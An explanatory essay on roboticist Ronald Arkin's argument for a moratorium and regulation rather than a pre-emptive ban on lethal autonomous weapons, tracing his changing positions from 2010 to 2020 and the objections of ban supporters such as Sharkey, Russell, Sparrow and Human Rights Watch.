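# Ronald Arkin's case for regulating rather than banning lethal autonomous weapons

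## The call for a ban and how Arkin's position developed

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), opposes a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Once activated, these weapons, which the press usually calls "killer robots", can select and attack targets without further human action. Arkin wants states to hold them back until research has settled whether they protect civilians better than human soldiers do, and to regulate their use after that. If they cannot protect civilians better, he would accept a ban. He took this position in 2013, in the months after the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to prohibit the weapons, and he has reworded it several times since.

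### Definitions, law and the treaty talks

States have not agreed on a definition of LAWS, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, noted in her foreword to UNODA (2017), a collection of expert papers. Each contributor used a different definition. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross used a broad one that covers any weapon that can search for, identify and attack targets by itself after launch. This includes some weapons already in service, among them missile-defence systems, torpedoes and loitering munitions (missiles that circle until they find a target). Arkin's chapter in the same collection takes a similar view. To a roboticist, autonomy means that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand, and it implies neither free will nor moral agency.

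Some governments define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) much more narrowly. At the first UN talks on the subject, in May 2014, France wanted to exclude existing automated and remotely controlled systems, and most delegations spoke of LAWS as weapons that nobody had yet developed, according to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014). Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that seeks a ban. A ban or a moratorium would cover very different weapons under the two definitions.

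No treaty deals specifically with LAWS, but international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, applies to them as it does to any weapon. Two of its rules dominate the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must also spare fighters who have surrendered or been put out of action by wounds. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break these rules.

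All these duties fall on people. Davison explained in the UNODA collection that a commander cannot transfer them to a machine, so anyone who uses a LAWS must still be able to make the legal judgements. He gave the example of a mobile weapon that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or a communication link. The commander who authorised it does not know exactly where or when it will strike, so may be unable to judge proportionality or react if civilians arrive.

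The main forum for governments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on LAWS the following May. They met again in 2015 and 2016, and in December 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

States at such talks can choose between several kinds of restriction:

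- A pre-emptive ban is a permanent treaty prohibition adopted before a weapon is in wide use. The CCW already contains one, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.
- A moratorium is a suspension that ends after a set time or when a stated condition is met. Its force depends on which activities it suspends (research, development, deployment) and on how demanding the condition is.
- Regulation permits a weapon but limits where, when and how forces may use it. The CCW's rules on landmines and incendiary weapons near populated areas are of this kind.

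Past efforts to regulate weapons have had mixed results. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reviewed past arms control treaties for UNODA and found that simple rules had the best record. Complicated rules that allow a weapon in some wartime circumstances and forbid it in others, such as the landmine rules, had done worse. Pre-emptive bans also have a weakness, because the drafters must define a weapon that does not exist yet. For example, the Hague declarations of 1899 prohibited gas-filled projectiles, but Germany released gas from canisters instead in the First World War.

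### Arkin before November 2012

Arkin joined Georgia Tech in 1987, the year of his doctorate, and built a laboratory for mobile robots whose behaviour often imitates that of animals. Much of its funding came from the military. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a set of slides for a defence-industry conference, Arkin (2014) listed the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Army and the Navy among his funders, along with private consulting for companies such as Lockheed Martin. The military also funded his work on ethics. His vita, Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin*, records a $290,437 grant from the Army Research Office for "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment", which ran from July 2006 to June 2009. The grant was small for his laboratory, which had received more than $1 million for each of three earlier DARPA projects. Readers may reasonably weigh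 these ties when they judge his argument, though Arkin has disclosed them himself.

In spring 2009 Arkin published a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which set out a design for software to keep an armed robot within the law. In 2010 he published *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a journal article drawn mainly from the book. In it he put forward the thesis he has defended ever since, that autonomous systems could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do, and that civilians would benefit. He assumed that wars would continue and that armies would end up using autonomous robots in them.

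The 2010 article proposes nothing to governments and mentions neither a ban nor a moratorium. Arkin wrote that something must be done "to restrain the technology itself", by which he meant building restraint into its design. The unsolved problems he listed are engineering problems, including turning treaties into rules a machine can process, telling combatants from civilians, and making clear who is responsible for a robot's mission. He ended by appealing to other scientists, whom he hoped to interest in the work.

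Arkin was already in touch with people who thought about treaties. In September 2010 he spoke at a Workshop on Arms Control for Robots in Berlin, though his title, "Programming Ethical Behavior in Autonomous Armed UVs" (unmanned vehicles), again suggests a talk about design. His Georgia Tech vita also lists a presentation to the Assembly of the International Committee of the Red Cross in February 2011 and an article that year, written with ten co-authors, on the international governance of autonomous military robots. He was therefore addressing governance before campaigners pressed the issue. But his 2010 article did not say whether states should prohibit the weapons, a question few people were asking at the time.

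### A ban, a directive and a moratorium

That changed within five months. One of Arkin's 2014 slides lists three documents under the heading "Calls for Ban or Restrictions". Human Rights Watch published the first, *Losing Humanity*, on 19 November 2012, and called for a ban. The US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems two days later. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for a moratorium in his report of 9 April 2013.

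The Pentagon's directive is the hardest of these to classify. Arkin has called it a "quasi-moratorium" because it restricted the development and deployment of certain classes of lethal robots. American diplomats told the CCW in 2014 that it allows for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and demands rigorous verification and testing. Designers must also ensure that a weapon finishes an engagement within the time its operators intended, or else stops or requests further human input. Because the directive sets conditions an armed force must meet before fielding a weapon, it is closer to regulation than to a suspension. It also binds only one country.

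Heyns's report had the larger diplomatic effect. He presented it to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and Wareham describes the session as the first multilateral discussion of the subject. Twenty nations responded, and several, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked for the CCW to take up the matter. By mid-November, 44 states had spoken publicly about the weapons and the CCW had adopted its mandate, which was fast for a body that works by consensus.

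Arkin responded in July 2013 with *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, published in the *AISB Quarterly*, a periodical on artificial intelligence. He supported Heyns's call for a moratorium but rejected a ban as premature. He had told advocates of a ban that they would do better to ask for a moratorium, yet he found even that "hard to envision" unless someone could show that the weapons clearly violated the laws of war. He thought a ban would be unenforceable even if states enacted one, and pointed to Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139. "The horse is out of the barn," he wrote, citing the Patriot missile and the Phalanx naval gun as weapons that already operated autonomously.

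The essay leaves somewhat unclear how much the moratorium was meant to add to existing law. Arkin held that IHL already forbids anyone to develop or use these systems until they can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality. On that reading, the law achieves much of what a moratorium would. He suggested that controlling the weapons' use under existing law might be a better strategy than an outright ban, but said he would not oppose their removal from the battlefield if international society decided on it. His endorsement of a moratorium was hedged enough that it is better read as a preference among the available options than as a campaign of his own.

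### Geneva, 2014

The following spring Arkin put his case to two international meetings in Geneva. The first was the Red Cross's expert meeting on autonomous weapon systems, on 26–28 March 2014, which 21 states attended. His talk had the same title as the slides he showed to the defence industry that August, so the slides are a fair guide to what he was saying in that period, though not a transcript. In the slides, Arkin judged a moratorium "more appropriate at this time than a ban" and suggested that existing IHL may be adequate. On a slide titled "Lethal Autonomy is Inevitable", he wrote that the one thing that might prevent it was an international treaty or prohibition.

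The second was the CCW's first meeting of experts on LAWS, on 13–16 May. Siegel (2014), in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, reported that Arkin and Sharkey debated on the opening day. Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argued that there was no reliable way to make such weapons comply with IHL. He and Arkin had been having this dispute since at least 2010.

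Wareham, writing from the point of view of the campaign for a ban, gives a fuller account of what was said. Arkin told the delegates that a ban would be premature, and that nobody should deploy weapons that could not comply with IHL. He supported a moratorium "until we can agree upon definitions regarding what we are regulating", and until it was clear whether the technology could bring humanitarian benefits. Wareham's affiliation is a reason for caution, but this quotation is trustworthy because Arkin published almost the same sentence eighteen months later.

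Arkin got a cool reception. When the chair invited questions, there was silence before Jody Williams, a Nobel Peace laureate, asked when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She said that robots might be inevitable, but handing them life-and-death decisions was not. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, worried about people designing ever more lethal ways to kill, and Sierra Leone's delegation asked Arkin why he was so optimistic about a machine taking human life. In a later session, however, the American delegation took up his question of how the ethical calculation changes if the weapons reduce civilian casualties.

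At the meeting, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No country argued vigorously for the weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke of them as desirable. Most of the states that spoke agreed instead that people must keep "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions, but they did not specify what that would require.

Arkin's vita lists no further UN meetings among his invited talks. He kept lecturing on the same theme, often to military audiences. The Georgia Tech list includes talks to the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom in 2015, the NATO Defense College in 2018 and the Royal Danish Defence College in 2022. He next contributed to the UN's discussion in print, in 2017.

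### How the wording changed

In December 2015, Arkin replied to the case for a ban in *Counterpoint*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* (Arkin, 2015). He was more explicit about regulation than before. "Regulate LAWS usage instead of prohibiting them entirely," he wrote, and he proposed limiting the weapons to narrow missions, in wars between states, alongside human soldiers. He also extended the proposed moratorium to "the development and deployment of this technology".

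Arkin's November 2017 chapter in the UNODA collection is the exception in the sequence, because in it he asked for neither a ban nor a moratorium. He surveyed research projects on machine ethics, from undersea vehicles to care for the elderly, and estimated that battlefield use of such methods was "likely a decade or two away". He urged the field to move quickly so that any deployment would be safe and ethical, and pointed to efforts to write technical standards. The omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because the editors had assigned him the roboticist's perspective and Scharre's chapter covered arms control.

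Arkin again called for a moratorium in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, published in the *Boston Globe* on 26 October 2020. He wanted it to last until LAWS "can be shown to be safe and effective" (Arkin, 2020). By then he could also point to a joint article, published in 2019 with researchers who held very different views, as a sign that compromise was possible.

| Statement | What the moratorium suspends | What would end it | Position on a ban |
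|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin, July 2013 | Deployment | The technology meets international standards | Premature and unenforceable; not opposed if international society decides on it |
| Speech to the CCW, May 2014, in Wareham | Scope not stated; no deployment without compliance with IHL | Agreed definitions, and an answer on humanitarian benefits | Premature |
| Arkin, December 2015 | Development and deployment | Agreed definitions and an answer on benefits; elsewhere in the article, success in saving civilian lives | "Not averse" if the weapons cannot reduce civilian casualties |
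| Chapter in UNODA, November 2017 | No moratorium proposed | – | Not discussed |
| Arkin, October 2020 | LAWS in general; no release into warfare | Weapons shown to be safe and effective, with humanitarian benefits demonstrated | "Should be banned" if they cannot reduce collateral damage |

The 2015 version is the widest and the hardest to apply, because a halt to development, taken literally, could stop engineers from building the systems that would show whether Arkin is right. He evidently meant research to continue, since he asked for a "robust research agenda" in the same article, but he did not say where research ends and development begins. In 2020 he avoided this difficulty by recommending continued research, no use of the weapons in war until they had demonstrated humanitarian benefits, and further discussion of the way forward. In practice that is close to the moratorium on deployment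 he had supported in 2013.

The condition for lifting the moratorium changed more. In 2013 the weapons had to meet international legal standards. Arkin also compared them with human soldiers in that essay, when describing the goal of his research. In 2014 and 2015 he wanted the moratorium to last until people had found out whether the weapons could bring humanitarian benefits. A clear "no" would also have ended it, presumably in favour of a ban. By 2020 whoever wanted to use the weapons had to show that they would cause fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do, and an inconclusive result would leave the moratorium in place. Arkin's 2020 article did not name a body that would decide whether a weapon had met this threshold.

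Arkin's position on a ban became firmer over time. In 2015 he was "not averse" to one, meaning that he would tolerate it. Five years later he was saying what states ought to do if the technology failed.

Arkin's research thesis barely changed. In 2010 he wrote that he did not expect an autonomous system to be perfectly ethical in battle, but was convinced it could behave more ethically than human soldiers. He repeated the sentence in 2014, 2015 and 2020 with small changes, mostly to the timing. Robots "can" do this in the 2010 version, can "ultimately" do it in 2015 and will "eventually" be able to do it in 2020. The advantages he claimed for robots also stayed largely the same.

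Arkin has been a little less consistent about inevitability. He predicted it flatly in 2010, but in 2013 he called the use of lethal force by autonomous systems inevitable "perhaps unless outlawed by international law", and doubted that anyone could enforce such a law. In the UNODA chapter he attributed the belief to "many experts" and cited his own 2009 book as an example. In the 2020 *Globe* article he wrote instead that humankind's tendency toward war seems inevitable, and repeated a hope from his book that LAWS would never be needed.

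## Arkin's argument for a moratorium and regulation

The same six steps recur in the essays, slides and articles that Arkin wrote between 2013 and 2020. In their strongest form they run as follows:

1. People will go on fighting wars.
2. Soldiers under the stress of battle often break IHL, and neither law nor training has stopped them.
3. Engineers could eventually build machines that obey IHL better than soldiers do, at least in narrow missions.
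4. Human performance is the right standard. A machine has to do better than soldiers do, and it need not be perfect.
5. If machines meet that standard, they will save civilian lives, and armed forces may have a moral duty to use them.
6. Nobody knows yet whether machines can meet it, and a pre-emptive ban would cut short the research that could settle the question.

Arkin concludes from these steps that there should be a moratorium, followed by regulation or a ban depending on the research findings. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, an article on the ethics of these weapons, ranks his argument as by far the most compelling case that the weapons could bring moral gains.

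Arkin's argument for continuing research depends on a reasonable chance, rather than proof, that machines could outperform soldiers, and on enough lives being at stake to make it worth finding out. An opponent who thinks the chance is small still has to explain why the research should stop. Because the argument rests only on a chance, it does not justify fielding lethal autonomous weapons now.

### Soldiers' conduct and the 2006 survey

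In his 2013 essay, Arkin listed common explanations for war crimes, including revenge after heavy losses, weak leadership when commanders change often, contempt for the enemy, poor training, unclear orders, pressure for a high body count, and the pleasure some people take in killing. Atrocities have persisted through about 150 years of humanitarian law, and he concluded that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain".

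His main evidence is a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The commanding general in Iraq requested it, chiefly to learn about the troops' mental health and the care available to them. The team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and drew on focus groups and interviews with commanders, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Three earlier surveys of the same kind had not asked about battlefield ethics.

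The answers worried the Army. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and an even smaller share of the Marines (38%) thought that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, according to *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, a U.S. Army article about a letter the commander in Iraq wrote to his troops after the results came out. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants. In his 2014 slides, Arkin explained that mistreatment meant needlessly damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking someone needlessly. He added that 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

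Arkin did not exaggerate these results. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives figures for the soldiers alone, and they are worse. It reports that 13% of soldiers had needlessly damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant, so at least 13% had done one or the other. It also reports that 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, whereas Arkin's slides imply 55%. It is unclear why the two sets of figures differ.

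However, the questions Arkin quotes concern attitudes, damaged property, blows and loyalty to comrades, not deaths. A soldier may have no respect for Iraqis without ever shooting one, or may kill a family by mistake at a checkpoint despite respecting them. The answers also do not show how many civilians died from crimes, how many from honest errors and how many from lawful attacks. Arkin therefore went beyond his evidence in 2020 when he cited the survey and then wrote that "as a result" civilian casualties occur at "staggering rates".

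The survey does support a link between stress and misconduct. According to Arkin's slides, angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels of anger. When Warner and colleagues studied one brigade in Iraq more closely, they found that heavy exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Post-traumatic stress did not predict it once they controlled for combat exposure. Their data were anonymous self-reports too, and they accepted that some soldiers may have hidden what they had done, in which case the true rates were higher.

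The same researchers evaluated better training, a remedy about which Arkin is pessimistic. Officers and sergeants in the brigade spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing film clips about ethical dilemmas with the soldiers they led. Before the training, 13.6% of a sample of 397 soldiers reported needlessly damaging property. About three months afterward, 5.0% of a second sample of 421 did. Willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. The fall in hitting and kicking, from 6.1% to 3.3%, was too small to rule out chance. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, it suggests that human conduct can improve, which would raise the standard a machine must beat. Arkin (2015) partly allowed for this when he welcomed other technical approaches, such as software that advises soldiers on ethical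 decisions.

### Why machines might do better

Arkin gives six reasons why robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. The most distinctive is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a distant figure is holding a rifle or a spade may die by waiting to find out, and training in Iraq taught soldiers that they always have the right to protect themselves. Arkin argues that a machine has no inherent right of self-defence, so its commander could order it to hold fire and move closer to check, even if the enemy might destroy it.

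Arkin also argues that robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as through-wall radar and acoustic and seismic detectors. He adds that, before firing, they could combine data from many distant sensors and intelligence sources faster than any person could.

Robots would also be free of the fear, anger and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgement. The survey evidence supports this reason best, since it links troops' mistreatment of civilians to anger and intense combat.

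A related advantage is that machines could avoid what psychologists call "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already believe and to distort or ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin's example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's instruments recorded it climbing. A machine that used the instrument readings would not have made that mistake. But engineers can also build expectations into software, for example through the list of threats it is set to look for, so they would have to design and test for this advantage.

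Arkin's last reason is that robots working in a team with soldiers could record everyone's conduct and report violations. This would help where soldiers don't report one another, and knowing that a robot was watching might deter some abuses.

Some of these reasons don't specifically support autonomy. An army can also sacrifice a remotely controlled robot or fit it with better sensors, and an unarmed robot could monitor soldiers. The case for letting the machine choose its targets depends mostly on speed and on removing fear, anger and fixed expectations from the decision. Arkin's partial answer is that abuses also occur with Predator and Reaper drones, which human operators control directly. He also thinks battles are becoming too fast for people to make sound decisions. In his guest post for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he left out the points about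 sensors and scenario fulfillment and kept the other four.

All six describe what engineers might build one day. Arkin sees "no fundamental scientific barriers" to building it, and in 2014 he was encouraged by self-driving cars and by IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He admits that machines must first be able to tell combatants from civilians in real battle conditions and recognise when an enemy has surrendered.

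### The human standard and precision weapons

In 2013 Arkin asked for robots that follow international humanitarian law better than soldiers do "without mission performance erosion", so a robot that never fires would not meet his standard. Engineers would not need to reproduce all of human morality to meet it.

Arkin assumes that better compliance with IHL means fewer civilian deaths, but it may not. Proportionality allows some attacks that will kill civilians, so a machine could apply the rule more accurately than officers do and still approve strikes that a cautious officer would have called off. His 2020 test, whether the machines cause fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do, is closer to what he says he cares about.

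If a machine does pass, Arkin suggests that there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use it. He says that Human Rights Watch described the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative in a February 2003 paper, before the invasion of Iraq. He argues that LAWS would in effect be mobile precision-guided munitions, steered away from civilians as well as towards a target. He therefore finds it contradictory that the same organisation wants to ban LAWS before research has shown whether they would protect noncombatants better.

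The comparison is good as far as consequences go, since it is hard to defend using a weapon when an available alternative kills fewer civilians. But guidance helps a bomb hit a target that a person has chosen, whereas a LAWS would choose the target itself, so Human Rights Watch can consistently support guided bombs and oppose LAWS. Its support also concerned weapons that already existed. Arkin's complaint is strongest against people who oppose LAWS only because they expect them to kill more civilians, since research could prove them wrong. People who think machines should never choose targets have no reason to wait for that research.

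The analogy is most persuasive in a case Arkin raises, a cruise missile that can decide when *not* to fire. A person has already launched the missile at a target. If civilians have since arrived, software that calls off the strike can save them without giving the machine any new power to kill.

### What Arkin would permit

Arkin would restrict how armed forces use LAWS even after the weapons had passed his test. He bases the restrictions on bounded morality, a term he takes from other writers on machine ethics. A machine with bounded morality meets moral standards only in the situations its designers prepared it for. Nobody should expect it to behave well in other situations, so commanders must not use it in them.

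He has proposed several limits on use:

- **Missions.** Arkin gives three examples of suitable tasks: clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone (DMZ), such as the one between the two Koreas.
- **Wars.** He would confine the weapons to high-intensity war between states and keep them out of counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. His slides suggest dropping leaflets as one way to reduce the chance of meeting civilians.
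- **Soldiers.** Robots would fight beside people and not replace them. In 2020 he gave as one reason that people must not forget how horrible war is.
- **Overrides.** Designers would have to let people intervene while the weapon is operating. He regards this as a way to secure meaningful human control.

A person would always remain responsible for what the weapon did, and armed forces would introduce the technology in careful stages.

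The DMZ fits this scheme best, because few civilians should be there and the machine stays in one place. Arkin's slides include a South Korean guard robot with an automatic mode that can decide to fire on its own. Room clearing is much harder, because anyone might be in the room. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues surveyed, more than a quarter of the soldiers had cleared or searched homes or other buildings, and they were fighting an insurgency. A room-clearing robot would need to recognise civilians and surrendering fighters, which Arkin lists as an unsolved problem.

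Excluding counterinsurgency also makes Arkin's evidence less relevant to his proposal. The survey covers troops fighting insurgents in Iraq, and he would not send LAWS to such a war. Soldiers also commit atrocities in wars between states, and he cites Japan's conduct in the Second World War. But to show how many lives LAWS could save, he needs evidence about soldiers' conduct in the wars where he would allow these weapons.

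Arkin's slides call for both "positive and negative" overrides, which presumably means that a person could order the robot to fire as well as to stop. Stopping it adds protection for civilians, but an order to fire after the software has refused could remove the restraint that was supposed to make the robot better than an angry soldier. Arkin is aware of this risk and includes "overrides in wrong hands" in his list of reasons against autonomy.

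### The joint proposal of 2019

In October 2019 Arkin co-wrote a compromise, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, with Paul Scharre and five AI and robotics researchers: Leslie Kaelbling, Stuart Russell, Dorsa Sadigh, Bart Selman and Toby Walsh. Russell and Walsh were prominent supporters of a ban. The group accepted that LAWS might "fundamentally alter humanity's relationship with violence in war", and that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to noncombatants. They noted that states had considered options ranging from a pre-emptive treaty to better enforcement of existing law, but had not reached a consensus.

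They proposed a time-limited moratorium with exceptions, along with other measures. This offered supporters of a ban some restraint while the argument continued. Arkin gave up less than they did because he already favoured a moratorium. But this one could expire before anyone had shown that the weapons were safe, unlike the moratorium he called for on his own a year later.

### Is the argument consistent?

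Research can continue under a moratorium that suspends only deployment. Arkin and his colleagues tested their prototype in simulation, so a rule against fielding weapons would not have applied to it. The 2015 version of the moratorium also suspends development. A reasonable boundary for that version would allow simulations, research on recognising civilians, and software that advises soldiers, but forbid building a complete weapon ready for service.

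Arkin warned his colleagues that if their work is of any value, someone will eventually use it in a military system. Software that recognises civilians well enough to spare them can also help a weapon find people to attack. Research during the moratorium would therefore make LAWS easier to build, and a government that wanted to leave early would have a better weapon. Arkin accepts this risk because he expects armed forces to develop the technology anyway.

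If LAWS were inevitable whatever governments did, a moratorium would be as futile as a ban. Arkin can consistently support a moratorium if he means only that armed forces will adopt the weapons unless international law stops them. But then he cannot use inevitability as an argument against a ban, since a ban might prevent that adoption. His doubts about enforcing a ban also apply to a moratorium, because states would still have to agree on what they are suspending and trust one another not to cheat. A moratorium's one practical advantage is that governments may find it easier to give up a weapon temporarily than permanently.

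The condition for a ban is the least developed part of Arkin's position. He has set no date by which researchers must show that LAWS can reduce noncombatant casualties, and repeated failure would not prove that success is impossible. In 2015 he said that if AI researchers collectively declared the goal out of reach, he would take them to be asserting that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable, which hardly any of them believe. That inference is hasty, since a researcher could expect great progress in AI and still doubt that anyone can make a weapon reliable enough in battle. It also suggests that Arkin would be slow to accept that his condition for a ban had been met. The harm from such a delay would depend on whether states observed the moratorium.

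## The case for a ban and the replies to it

Supporters of a ban expect LAWS to change how wars start and spread, as well as how armies fight them. Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, called the weapons a new method of war rather than just a new type of armament in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (Goose, 2015). He set out his full case that December in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, an exchange in Communications of the ACM for which Arkin wrote *Counterpoint*.

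Goose feared that once one country had LAWS, others would feel obliged to follow, that autocrats could turn the weapons on their own people, and that leaders who were not risking their own soldiers would go to war more readily. He also thought it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill, because machines lack the compassion that often stops people from killing. He appealed to the Martens Clause of the Geneva Conventions, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Most of the audiences he had spoken to recoiled from the weapons, and he concluded that LAWS would probably fail that standard.

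Goose accepted that nobody had proved whether the technical problems could be solved. Arkin concludes from this uncertainty that research should continue while armies refrain from using the weapons. Goose argued that, under the precautionary principle, states should act before they are certain, because they could not recall the weapons once they had spread. The two men disagree about whether it would be worse to ban a weapon that would have saved civilians or to wait too long to ban one that kills them.

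Stuart Russell, who signed the 2019 compromise with Arkin, argues for a ban on grounds that would hold even if the robots made no mistakes. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his article in Issues in Science and Technology, he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Since nobody has to supervise each one, a single order could send them all to kill every man of fighting age in a city. Russell thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidents, such as a robot shooting a child who is holding a toy gun.

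Arkin's test does not address the danger of massacres. A weapon could tell people apart perfectly and still carry one out, and better recognition would make it easier to massacre a particular group. His limits on missions would forbid this, but would restrain only governments that accepted them.

### Can machines apply the law?

Sharkey, who debated Arkin at the UN in 2014, had set out the legal objection a year earlier in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, written with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013). They argued that a machine can use its sensors to identify a human being but not much more. The law does not help the programmer, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. They gave the example of Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars whose signals are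 not on its list of friendly ones. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a hospital.

Sharkey and Suchman divided proportionality into two problems. The "easy" problem is to limit the damage once somebody has chosen a target, by selecting a suitable munition and aiming it accurately. They thought Arkin's claim that robots could calculate proportionality better than people applied only to this problem. The "hard" problem is to decide whether to attack at all, which requires judging how many civilian lives a military gain is worth and whether a strike would do more harm than good by turning local people against the attacker. They saw no formula for this decision and wanted an accountable commander to make it.

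Arkin answers that the machines should be limited to narrow missions, where they would not need the full range of human judgement. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, supports a ban but concedes much of this. Few civilians are present in submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on air defences, and tanks and warships have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. In these settings, he writes, the claim that machines could never tell military from civilian objects "simply looks false".

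Narrow missions work because people make the hard judgements. If a commander has judged that every armoured vehicle in an empty stretch of desert is worth destroying, the machine only has to recognise armoured vehicles. This approach fails if refugees arrive, or if the battle moves on and destroying the vehicles no longer serves a purpose. Surrender also remains a problem. An unconscious soldier can look much like one lying in ambush, and a warship whose guns no longer work may have the same radar profile as before. Some writers have suggested that soldiers carry a beacon to signal surrender, but an unconscious soldier could not switch it on.

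Sparrow and Arkin also differ on where autonomous weapons would be suitable. Sparrow thought lawful use against infantry in towns was unlikely for the foreseeable future, which would rule out clearing rooms.

Arkin's other safeguard is a human who can intervene. Sparrow replies that a robot unable to judge a moral question cannot be relied on to notice that it should ask for help. An army could avoid this by requiring the robot to ask before every attack, but the robot would no longer be a lethal autonomous weapon.

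Some of these technical doubts have become less convincing. Sharkey and Suchman expected that within 50 years machines would manage at most limited visual discrimination in tightly constrained circumstances. Russell thought in 2015 that machines probably could not beat people at recognising legitimate targets, but later noted that their capabilities had advanced. Such progress helps less with the hard problem, because recognising targets better does not determine what a military objective is worth.

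### Is the comparison with soldiers fair?

Arkin compares the recorded behaviour of real soldiers with the expected behaviour of robots that nobody has built. Karolina Zawieska, a researcher at a Polish institute for automation, objected to this in her chapter for UNODA. She accepted that people do not always act ethically, but called it fallacious to suggest that they generally behave badly. She warned that this suggestion encourages the belief that only machines can improve conduct in war. The 2006 survey partly supports her, since most of the troops reported no mistreatment of noncombatants.

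Sharkey and Suchman suspected that Arkin's language made the robots sound better than they were. One of his designs includes a number called "guilt", which rises whenever a person tells the system that it has violated a rule. The robot stops firing when the number passes a set threshold. Sharkey and Suchman compared this mechanism to a thermostat and thought "weapons disabler" would be a more accurate name. Their criticism of the name is fair, but the mechanism could still save lives.

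Arkin can defend the comparison as a hypothesis for research, since his moratorium does not ask anyone to trust a robot before testing it.

Arkin has more trouble defending the assumption that commanders want restraint. Zawieska argued that designers may see little practical reason to limit a weapon's lethality, since military research aims mainly at tactical superiority, a point for which she cited Arkin's own 2009 book. Bjarte Østvold complained in a letter to Communications of the ACM that Arkin tacitly assumed that only benevolent forces would use the weapons and that nobody would corrupt their moral performance. Scharre wrote in the UNODA collection that an autonomous system could be "the perfect soldier, never violating its orders". That is reassuring only if the orders are lawful, because a robot ordered to shoot prisoners would refuse only if its owners had left its restraining software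 on, whereas a human soldier might refuse anyway.

Testing a weapon cannot establish whether a government will later remove its safeguards, because a test shows only how the weapon behaves with the settings the testers chose. But a ban has a similar weakness, since a government willing to remove the safeguards may also be willing to break a treaty.

Østvold also pointed out that Arkin's reasons for autonomous robots are equally good reasons for putting automatic safeguards on weapons that people control. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a similar argument: if software can tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, it should advise the soldiers. Arkin welcomes such software, but in the UNODA collection he still supports autonomous weapons because radio links can fail and human decisions are slow. Sparrow gives the example of submarines, which have to keep radio silence to avoid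 detection.

Those are good military reasons for autonomy, but to make the humanitarian case, Arkin needs to show that LAWS would protect civilians better than soldiers who have the same sensors and warnings. This is harder than showing that LAWS would protect them better than soldiers without those aids.

### Would fewer civilian deaths settle the matter?

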